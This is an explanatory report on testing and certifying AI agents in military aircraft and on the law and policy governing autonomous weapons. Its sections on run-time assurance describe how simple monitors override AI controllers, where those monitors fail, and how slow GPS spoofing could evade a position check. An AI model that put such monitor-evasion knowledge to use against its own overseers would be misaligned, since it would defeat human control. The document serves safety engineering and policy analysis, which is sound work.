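A pilot with only six seconds to step in depends on the machine failing very rarely, so someone has to establish before the flight how often it fails. Flight tests can show that a system usually works, but showing that it almost never fails would take far more hours than any test programme flies. Engineers therefore also add a simple monitor that overrules complex software when necessary. The monitor can stop an aircraft from flying too low or leaving its assigned area, but it can't check whether the aircraft is attacking the right target.

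### Evidence for fixed rules and for learned agents

Conventional aviation standards assume that engineers can state in advance what software should do, trace each requirement to the code, and check it with repeatable tests. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why learned software fits this approach badly.

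A conventional requirement might be that the flight computer never commands more than 9 g. An engineer can point to the lines of code that apply this limit, and a tester can request 8.9, 9 and 9.1 g and check the results. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, because untested code may hide a fault. Test pilots then fly at the edges of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads that are safe for the aircraft. If the aircraft behaves well there and its controls follow known equations, engineers can usually predict how it will behave within the envelope.

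A learned agent's behaviour comes from a large set of numbers rather than from coded rules such as "turn away when the opponent is behind you", and an engineer cannot tell what any one of those numbers means. Structural coverage also stops being useful. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input runs through the whole neural network to some degree, so a single test can give 100 percent coverage.

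Testing at the edges of the envelope is also less informative, because a network may respond very differently to two similar situations in the middle. There are too many edges to test them all. If an agent receives 20 numbers, covering every combination of their lowest and highest values requires more than a million tests. At one minute each, these would take two years if run nonstop.

Once developers have fixed a learned agent's settings, it will normally give the same command whenever it receives the same input. Randomness is therefore not the main problem, although EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European standards group on AI in aviation, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the agents in these aircraft better when they write that the outputs of learned systems are neither random nor unpredictable. Engineers still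 cannot easily predict an agent's command for an input that nobody has tried, and the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists this among the main difficulties of testing autonomy. The guidebook adds that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow or untestable. For instance, a tester cannot check a goal such as "win the dogfight" line by line.

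### What a clean test record shows

When engineers can't read a system's behaviour from its code, they have to rely more on counting failures. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record still allows at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent:

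(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the tests would have had a more than 95 percent chance of producing at least one failure.

| Record without a failure | Failure rate it still allows |
|---|---|
| 14 trials | 19% |
| 100 trials | 3% |
| 1,670 trials | 0.18% |
| 300,000 flight hours | 1 in 100,000 hours |
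| 3 billion flight hours | 1 in a billion hours |

Even if the agents had flown all of Have Remy's 100 or so test points perfectly, their true failure rate could therefore still have been about 3 percent. The 1,670 trials match the number of automatic pull-ups in AFRL's tests of Auto GCAS. The last row is the civil standard for failures that could cause a disaster, as given in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021).

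One aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years to complete 300,000 hours. A hundred aircraft flying 300 hours a year each would need ten years. If the system failed once during testing, the testers would need about 474,000 hours in total to support the same claim. Even a system that fails on average once in a million hours, ten times better than required, has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 300,000 hours.

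The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A hundred repeats of the same intercept provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one trial than of a hundred independent ones. Suppose an enemy jams the radar on one mission in 20 and the agent fails on half of those missions. Its failure rate in war will be at least 2.5 percent, but tests without jamming will not reveal these failures, however many are run.

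### Simulation and software updates

Engineers can test an agent for more hours in simulation than in real aircraft. They can also simulate conditions too dangerous to fly on purpose, such as an engine failure during a dogfight. When an agent crashes in a simulator, engineers have found a possible fault without losing an aircraft.

A lack of crashes in simulation is weaker evidence. A million simulated hours without a failure show that the agent fails no more than about three times per million hours in the simulator. But if the simulator leaves out an event that happens once in 10,000 real flight hours and always makes the agent fail, the real failure rate is at least one per 10,000 hours, and longer simulation will not reveal it.

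Engineers therefore need real flights to check the simulator. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an X-62A simulation whose developers used flight-test data to work out how the jet responds in various conditions, then combined the results into one model. Testers can search a model checked in this way for conditions in which an agent's behaviour changes sharply, then concentrate their scarce flight hours on those conditions. The Pentagon's guidebook also recommends combining real aircraft, people in simulators and computer-generated forces in the same tests. A real jet can then face an enemy formation that the testers could not afford to fly.

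A software update can make much of this evidence out of date. When engineers change one rule in conventional software, they can trace which requirements the change affects and repeat the tests for those requirements. Retraining a network can change most of its settings, so nobody can assume that it still behaves safely where the old version did. Moving the same network to a different computer may also make evidence out of date. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects an impact analysis after such a move, and that the earlier certification doesn't automatically carry over.

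Frequent updates make it hard to build a long test record for any one version. If developers update an agent every month, 100 aircraft flying 300 hours a year each will collect only 2,500 hours on each version. Even with no failures, a record of that length cannot rule out a failure rate of one in about 800 hours. A Department of Defense guidebook suggests a way to use evidence from several versions. Testers plot major failures, losses of control and wrong decisions over time, then fit a curve to predict when the system will be good enough. This is useful for judging whether development is on course. It is less useful for approving a particular version, which may be better on average but worse in one rare situation. The guidebook also warns that most such curves ignore changes in the environment.

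### A monitor and a backup

Run-time assurance makes safety depend less on the agent, by adding a simple, trusted monitor that overrides a complex controller before it breaks a safety limit. Auto GCAS is an early example in which the complex controller is a human pilot. The basic version works in five steps:

1. The complex controller, such as an AI agent, proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft followed the command for a moment and then switched to a trusted backup.
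3. If the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, the backup takes over and flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have tested thoroughly, such as a pull-up or a level turn.
5. When the aircraft is well inside its limits and the agent's commands are safe again, the monitor returns control. It waits for some extra margin so that control doesn't switch rapidly back and forth.

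For this to work, the aircraft must always be able to reach a safe state and stay there. Being within the limits now is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it.

Suppose an agent must keep a jet above 3,000 metres, and the jet is descending at 100 metres a second. The backup can slow the descent by 20 metres a second every second, so it needs five seconds and 250 metres to level off. If 0.6 seconds pass between the monitor's last check and the start of the pull-up, the jet loses another 60 metres. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup no lower than 3,310 metres. If it switched at 3,200 metres, the backup could not stop the descent before the jet fell below 3,000.

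The height the backup needs to stop a descent is *v*²/2*a* + *vt*, where *v* is the rate of descent, *a* is how quickly the backup can reduce it, and *t* is the delay before it starts to do so. This height rises faster than the rate of descent, from zero in level flight to 1,120 metres at 200 metres a second. A fixed safety margin would therefore work no better here than a fixed trigger altitude would for Auto GCAS.

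With this arrangement, engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup to the highest standard, but not the agent. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers also do not have to repeat that work when the agent changes, which removes part of the problem with updates. However, Hobbs and colleagues do not regard run-time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the agent. An agent that keeps triggering the backup may stay safe, but it will not complete its mission.

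### Limits tested on the X-62A

A sudden switch can disrupt a manoeuvre. The filter in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, which flew on the X-62A in September 2024, avoids this by mixing the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−β*h*)

Here *h* is the smallest margin the aircraft would have if the backup took over now, and β sets how early the mixing starts. If β were 0.01 per metre, the backup would have 5 percent of the command at a margin of 300 metres, 37 percent at 100 metres, and full control at zero. When several limits apply, the filter uses the one with the smallest margin.

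The backup was a level 180-degree turn, which takes the jet away from a boundary without changing its height. In one test, the pilot started just below 21,000 feet and tried to fly through a ceiling at 22,700 feet, then through a floor at 18,700 feet, but the filter kept the jet between them. In another, the pilot tried to pull far more than the 4 g limit, and the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responds with a slight delay. Engineers should therefore set the filter's limits slightly inside the limits that must not be exceeded.

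A human pilot flew all 14 test points, which is a fair way to test a filter because a pilot can deliberately try to break its limits. The tests did not show how the filter would interact with an agent that issues commands in patterns no pilot would use. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* had applied similar protection to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation, where tuning the protection's settings prevented the controller from breaking its limits.

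HAVE HOLIDAYS continued this work on the real X-62A in April 2026. Kohler reports that the project put an outside company's agent on the jet and tested enhanced safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their users set. Search's agent needed this kind of protection, because it turned the wrong way while trying to stay inside a marked area. The team finished ground testing for HAVE HOLIDAYS and HAVE HEAT within three months, and a U.S. Air Force (2026) photo caption dates one HAVE HOLIDAYS mission to 29 April.

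Kohler's account does not give the number of runs, how often the rules intervened or whether the aircraft ever broke a limit. The number of interventions matters most for judging the result, because if the agent never came near a limit, the rules were never tested, and the absence of violations would be evidence about the agent rather than the rules.

### What a monitor cannot judge

A monitor works well for limits it can measure, such as height, load, distance from another aircraft or position relative to a boundary. It cannot protect against a wrong identification in the same way. To detect that the agent has mistaken an airliner for a bomber, the monitor would need a more reliable classifier than the agent's, and engineers who had one would use it in the agent itself.

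Weapons do have a simple backup, which is not to fire. A monitor could block every release outside a permitted area, or against any aircraft that answers the coded radio query for friendly forces. This would prevent some mistakes, but it would not protect an airliner inside the permitted area or a friendly jet with a broken transponder. A person with a veto may catch some of these cases if they have enough time and independent information.

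Poor tactics are even harder to guard against, because a fighter in combat may have no safe state to return to. The X-62A's level turn works well as a response to a boundary, but it could make the jet an easy target for an enemy missile. An agent could also stay within every limit while wasting its missiles on a decoy or leaving a wingman undefended.

### Two aircraft lost to ordinary faults

Two losses since the start of 2025 involved no known mistake by an AI agent. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash* describes one of them. On 28 January 2025, the nose landing gear of an F-35A at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska did not retract properly because water in its hydraulic fluid had frozen. The pilot ran several checklists, joined a conference call with engineers and tried to centre the nose gear, without success. During these attempts,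 ice in the main landing gear kept its struts from fully extending. All the valid weight-on-wheels sensors then indicated that the jet was on the ground. The flight-control software switched to its rules for an aircraft on the ground, which made the jet uncontrollable in the air, and the pilot ejected.

The software followed its rule using false information. Run-time assurance has the same weakness, because it relies on sensor readings to decide when to switch between controllers. A monitor that receives the wrong height could let an agent fly into the ground, or take control from one that was flying safely.

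Extra sensors help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false reading on one flight in 1,000. If the faults are independent, both will be wrong on one flight in a million. If ice also makes both wrong together on one flight in 10,000, this will happen about a hundred times as often. A different kind of measurement, such as height from a radar altimeter, might have exposed the contradiction in Alaska. But each extra check adds software for engineers to verify.

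The second aircraft, an uncrewed YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, near an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot is separate from the mission autonomy software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026).

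General Atomics' president, David Alexander, said in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) that the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours. That autopilot is used on long-endurance drones that don't manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new one for tight turns, which had made only about 43 flights. Even 43 flights without a problem would have been consistent with a failure rate of 7 percent per flight.

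A wrong weight could also make a safety monitor switch to the backup too late. In the earlier altitude example, suppose the aircraft is 20 percent heavier than the monitor calculates and the wings are already producing all the lift they can. The backup then needs about 330 metres to stop the descent instead of 250. A jet that switched at 3,310 metres, the correct height for the calculated weight, would end up more than 80 metres below the floor. Hobbs and colleagues point out that guarantees from a model are invalid when the real aircraft differs significantly from it. Engineers can allow for some error by planning for the worst likely weight, but the monitor will then intervene earlier.

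The YFQ-42A resumed flying in May after a crash and a software fix that technical authorities had approved. In Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich defends accepting more risk in testing to reduce risk in operations. That is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft over a desert, and the crash exposed a fault that engineers could isolate and correct. Engineers may find it harder to correct a bad turn by a learned agent, because retraining the agent to remove one mistake can change its behaviour elsewhere.

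### Jamming, spoofing and opponents who learn

An enemy deliberately looks for an aircraft's weak points, unlike natural hazards such as ice. Jamming drowns out a signal, such as GPS or the radio link to an operator. Spoofing replaces it with a false one, which is usually harder to notice than a lost signal.

Spoofing can also defeat run-time assurance. A monitor that relies on GPS cannot enforce a boundary if the GPS position is two kilometres out. It can compare GPS with inertial navigation, which works out the aircraft's position from its measured movements, without any outside signal. But if inertial navigation can drift by up to 1.5 kilometres an hour, a false GPS signal that shifts the position more slowly than that will look like normal drift. A slow attack could move the aircraft more than a kilometre in an hour without raising an alarm. Engineers can add a third source, such as a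 camera that recognises the terrain, or have the monitor keep the aircraft farther from the boundary as uncertainty about its position grows.

Opponents can also study how an agent behaves. They might send cheap decoys towards it, record which way it turns, and position a real fighter to exploit that turn. If an agent loses from one starting position in 1,000, random tests would give it a failure rate of 0.1 percent, but an enemy who discovered that position could try to create it in every fight. The 3/*n* rule would then no longer give a useful limit, because it assumes that conditions arise about as often in tests as in use.

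Developers can look for such weaknesses by training a second agent whose only reward comes from beating the first. Its wins show them what to fix, but if it fails, a cleverer opponent may still succeed. Developers could also let the first agent choose at random among several good manoeuvres, so that an enemy can't predict which one it will use. This also makes the agent harder to test, because it no longer responds to the same situation in the same way every time.

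The Pentagon's guidebook recommends adversarial testing, including tests that combine threats, because jamming and a decoy together may cause a failure that neither causes alone. It also notes that some adversarial conditions may be hard to simulate fully. Flight tests have not made up for this limitation. In 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* listed contested environments and uncooperative adversaries among the things missing from the X-62A. The aircraft has since used a live infrared sensor, but the published results describe no flight against an opponent trying to deceive it.

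### Military and civil guidance

The US Department of Defense has begun to write rules for testing such systems. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a later guidebook on autonomy cover testing during development. The autonomy guidebook is advisory and excludes decision aids that do not act physically, such as a tool that only ranks threats.

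Its most practical idea is task-based certification. Testers approve an autonomous system for one task at a time, just as an air force qualifies a new pilot for one kind of mission at a time. An uncrewed jet might first be approved to patrol an empty area, then to fly in formation, and only later to intercept another aircraft. Testers can match the evidence they require to the risk of each task, but they must collect it separately for each one. To show a failure rate of no more than 3 percent on each of ten tasks, they would need 100 trials of each task without a failure, or 1,000 in all. They would also have to test the transitions between tasks, because an agent that patrols and intercepts well may still switch between them at the wrong moment.

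Civil regulators are more cautious. Aviation authorities grade software by how much harm its failure could do, with level A the most serious. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept learned components only below levels A and B, and only if developers trained them by supervised learning before installation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. One such project is a small neural network by Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to airline pilots. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial at level D because it only advises the pilot. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough, but the network got no easier treatment for being a small part of a larger system.

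EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they left reinforcement learning, the usual method for air combat agents, for a future extension. A draft concept paper that EASA (2026) released in June, and left open for comment until 12 August, covers both reinforcement learning and advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) also warned that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and that AI systems may be sensitive to cyber threats and model updates.

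A joint European and American standard for machine learning in aircraft is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, so it would not cover a learned agent whose commands could crash the aircraft, unless regulators graded the agent lower because of a separate safeguard such as run-time assurance. Military authorities certify their own aircraft and do not have to wait for this standard, but without it they have to decide for themselves what evidence is enough.

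The FAA objects that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a model and includes too little on evaluating the finished product. It wants measured evidence, such as the expected error, how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. EASA also asks for numerical limits on how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. Such limits are normally valid only if the new data resemble the training data, and an enemy will try to create conditions that differ from those in training. Development records can show that an agent's training included no jamming, which 100 flights without a failure might not reveal, but they cannot show how often the agent fails when jammed.

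## Which decisions do laws and policies reserve for people?

Even with a good test record, an air force may need permission to hand a task to an agent, but for most tasks it needs very little. Rules on military autonomy mainly cover selecting and attacking targets, and barely address flying, evading missiles or advising a pilot. Auto GCAS, for instance, had to satisfy engineers and pilots, but rules on autonomous weapons don't cover it because it is not a weapon. Even for weapons, neither the main US policy nor any treaty requires a person to approve every shot.

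### The American directive

The US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It applies to armed aircraft with or without a crew. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes that the directive excludes unarmed aircraft and cyberspace capabilities.

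The 2023 text may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried update, particularly one that shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

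The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank them, time the shot and guide the missile.

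A weapon that selects its own targets is still autonomous if a person can stop it. The directive calls this kind "operator-supervised". A wingman that counts down from six and then fires at a target it chose is therefore an autonomous weapon system, even though its pilot can veto the shot.

Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. A commander who decides where, when and against what to send a weapon is also exercising this judgement, so it need not come just before the shot.

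The Pentagon normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before forces receive it. Its head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. For uncrewed jets with replaceable mission software, which software changes need another review will depend on what counts as substantial.

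Some weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that protect bases, or vehicles with people aboard, from sudden or massed attacks by striking equipment rather than people;
- supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, again by striking equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

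The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, although a Defense Department official told NOTUS in 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that the 2012 version had no such requirement and that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The later revision did not add the requirement. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the revision, told Breaking Defense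 in 2023 that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon system.

The claim is more accurate as a description of current practice. Just Security concludes that the directive is most naturally read to mean that the United States does not now authorise the deployment of any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has never said so directly. But officials can approve such a weapon through the senior review. The Air Force's promise that a person will make every weapon-release decision for its uncrewed wingmen is therefore stricter than the directive, and the service could withdraw that promise without violating the directive.

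### Three orders to a wingman

The definitions are easiest to follow with examples. Suppose a fighter pilot can give an armed, uncrewed wingman any of these orders.

| Order | Who selects the target | Type of weapon system | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack this aircraft, which the software recommended | The pilot | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| Attack that flight of four fighters | The pilot, as a group | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
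| Shoot down any hostile aircraft that enters this area | The software | Autonomous | Needed, unless exempt |

In the first case, the category does not depend on how the pilot reached the decision. A pilot who glances at a recommendation and presses a button has selected the target just as much as one who studies the radar picture for a minute. The requirement for appropriate judgement might distinguish the two pilots, but the directive sets no minimum time and does not require a second source of information.

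The second order shows most clearly that a person need not approve every shot. The directive gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of a specific target group. The pilot approves the attack once, and the wingman may then fire four missiles in the order and at the times its software chooses.

The difficulty comes when the group breaks up. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. Aircraft scatter much faster. If the wingman loses track of one of the four fighters for a minute, and that fighter is flying at 250 metres a second, it could be anywhere within 15 kilometres of its last known position. After four minutes the radius is 60 kilometres and the area to search is 16 times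 as large. When the wingman then finds a fighter of the same type, its software must decide whether it is one the pilot selected. The second order resembles the third more closely the more often the software has to make that decision.

The same problem arises when an uncrewed aircraft loses its radio link. The directive then prohibits a semi-autonomous weapon on the aircraft from selecting new targets. The wingman could finish its attack on the flight of four but could not move on to another flight.

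In the third case, the pilot chooses an area and a type of target, and the software picks the individual target aircraft. The exemptions from senior review probably do not apply. A supervised wingman could defend itself against an incoming missile without that review, but patrolling open airspace is not defending a base, and a fighter with a pilot inside is not clearly just equipment. If General White's phrase for the Air Force's wingmen, "pilot-defined parameters", means orders of this kind, the wingmen would need the full review.

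A wingman designed to carry out all three orders would need it too, even if pilots only ever gave the first, because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no autonomous mode. Just Security points out, however, that some weapons capable of full autonomy are in service as semi-autonomous ones because of doctrine and policy alone. Outsiders cannot check how the Pentagon classified them. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the Pentagon does not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

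### British and Chinese policy

British policy is similar. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. The ministry rules out weapons that would operate without such involvement. An order to defend an area for an hour could therefore be acceptable in Britain if someone had set the area, the time and the permitted targets carefully enough. Like the Pentagon, the ministry has not specified how much involvement is enough.

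China's policy sounds stricter but would prohibit less. Its *Working Paper of the People's Republic of China on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, and proposes banning the latter. It lists five features of an unacceptable weapon:

- It is lethal.
- No person controls it at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
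- It learns by itself in ways that go beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, hardly any real weapon qualifies. A wingman that picked its own targets would fall outside the ban as long as it could be switched off. A military would have little reason to want a weapon that met this definition, so China could support a ban based on it and still build nearly anything it wanted.

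### What the law of armed conflict asks

The law of armed conflict applies to every weapon, whatever software it carries. Its main rules on attacks are in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Britain and China have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts that the basic rules of distinction and proportionality bind every country.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objects, never civilians. In the air, this depends mostly on identification, which classifiers do worst. The treaty also forbids attacks on aircrew who have parachuted from an aircraft in distress, so a wingman must not treat every object that leaves a damaged jet as a new target.

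The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no formula for comparing the two, and whether an attack is lawful can change within a minute. For example, a pilot might approve an attack on an enemy bomber over the sea, but a minute later the bomber has flown 15 kilometres and is above a town, where the wreckage could kill people. Shooting it down at that moment may be unlawful, even though the bomber is still a lawful target.

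Precautions are the steps people must take to avoid such results. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A wingman with no radio link cannot receive a cancellation, so whoever sends the aircraft has to set conditions for cancellation in advance, for example by having the approval expire after 30 seconds or lapse over land.

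The treaty places these duties on people and states, not on machines. It does not require a person to make a separate judgement for each missile, and lawyers disagree about how far ahead someone can make that judgement. Much depends on what counts as one attack. If an order to defend an area for an hour is a single attack, the pilot must be able to judge at the start that everything the wingman might do in that hour would be lawful. That may be possible over an empty sea where only enemy fighters fly, but it is much less plausible near an airline route. If each shot is a separate attack, it is unclear who has decided on the later ones.

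### Who answers for an error

Suppose one company's software mislabels an airliner as a bomber and recommends an attack. A pilot with little time to decide approves it, and a wingman aircraft running another company's software fires the missile. All the software except the classifier may have worked as intended, and the classifier's designers may have told the air force that it sometimes makes this mistake.

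The official American position places responsibility on "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself", in the words of the Defense Department official quoted by NOTUS. That establishes who must account for what happens, but not who is guilty of a crime. War crimes generally require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness, and a pilot who reasonably believed the label was correct has none of these. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent subordinates' crimes, but software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

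Sending wingmen into civilian traffic may be reckless if the commander has read that the classifier often confuses airliners with bombers, but may not be if the commander never received that information. This holds even if someone else in the organisation had it, as was the case with Patriot's misclassifications before 2003.

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible in law, because it answers for what its armed forces do. Even so, the families of people killed by a wingman's mistake might receive money from a government without a court ever deciding who was at fault. That happened after July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which had the Aegis air-defence system, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Nobody faced criminal charges. Victims' families sued the US government and companies that had helped make Aegis, but in *Koohi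 v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because they arose from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

Blame may also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car built to absorb a crash. The pilot who pressed the button is easy to identify, but the error became likely because of decisions made years earlier in several offices. If the wingman recorded what its sensors measured, what the software showed the pilot, which options the software left out and how long the pilot had to decide, investigators could at least tell a careless approval from one that no pilot could have made well.

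### The case for a binding treaty

Human Rights Watch (2023) wants an international treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Supporters of such a treaty usually argue for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 popularised in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but most versions require that someone understands how the weapon will behave where it is used, has enough information to judge the attack, and can limit or stop it.

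In its *ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and those designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the kinds of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, along with human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off in time. These limits might allow an order to defend an area of empty sea for ten minutes, but probably not an area near an airport.

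One argument for a treaty is that accountability is weak when nobody chose the particular victim. Another is that a country can change its own policy quickly and without other countries' consent. The memorandum of June 2026, for example, gave the Pentagon three months to rewrite the main American safeguard.

Opponents answer that if the states with the most advanced weapons stay out of a treaty, those that join accept a disadvantage and civilians gain little. Cheating would also be easy, because changing one setting can turn a wingman that waits for approval into one that doesn't. An inspector who checked the setting could not rule out a change an hour later.

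In 1995, however, governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people before such weapons had come into wide use. They did so under the same convention that now covers the talks on autonomous weapons. This precedent supports narrow bans, such as one on autonomous weapons that target people, better than a general rule about meaningful control, because a laser built to blind is much easier to define than a sufficient degree of control.

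### The case for existing law and national review

Governments that oppose a treaty argue that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whether a person or a program carries them out. The Additional Protocol also obliges its members to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful. National reviewers can examine one aircraft, its software and its intended use in detail that a treaty cannot cover, and they can use secret test data that no government would give to an international body. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) argue for improving these reviews and treat it as well known that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries do.

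However, secrecy can also hide bad reviews. Human Rights Watch asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers, and pointed out that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that a congressional watchdog found in October 2026 that some of the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, did not always follow its guidelines closely. Those are general AI guidelines, separate from the weapons directive, so the finding does not mean that anyone skipped a senior review, but it gives less reason to trust that internal rules are enough.

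National law could fill part of the gap between an internal directive and a treaty. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, describe a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force. The Senate's version, as NOTUS described it that summer, would also bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and would write some of the directive's testing rules for autonomous weapons into law. For planning attacks, the bill again calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them, although putting the standard in law would make it harder to repeal.

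### Could faster machines make fewer mistakes?

The White House memorandum claims that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (Arkin, 2009) makes this argument more fully. A robot feels no fear or anger, and because its survival matters less, it can wait for better information when a frightened person would shoot. An uncrewed wingman could take risks that a commander would not ask a pilot to take, such as flying closer to an unknown aircraft to identify it.

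The Vincennes case partly supports this. The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack. Software that compared their reports with the recorded altitude might have saved 290 people, but it could have done so by warning the crew, without any authority to fire.

A lower error rate also does not guarantee fewer errors. Suppose people make 100 attacks and 5 percent hit the wrong target. If software cuts the rate to 2 percent but is so fast that the same force makes 400 attacks, the number of mistaken attacks rises from five to eight.

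Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned of a related problem, that AI may select targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). NOTUS reports that in the early days of the war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. Faster software would not have corrected the label, only passed it on sooner. A person with time to check a recent photograph might have caught the mistake, though people were also involved in that attack.

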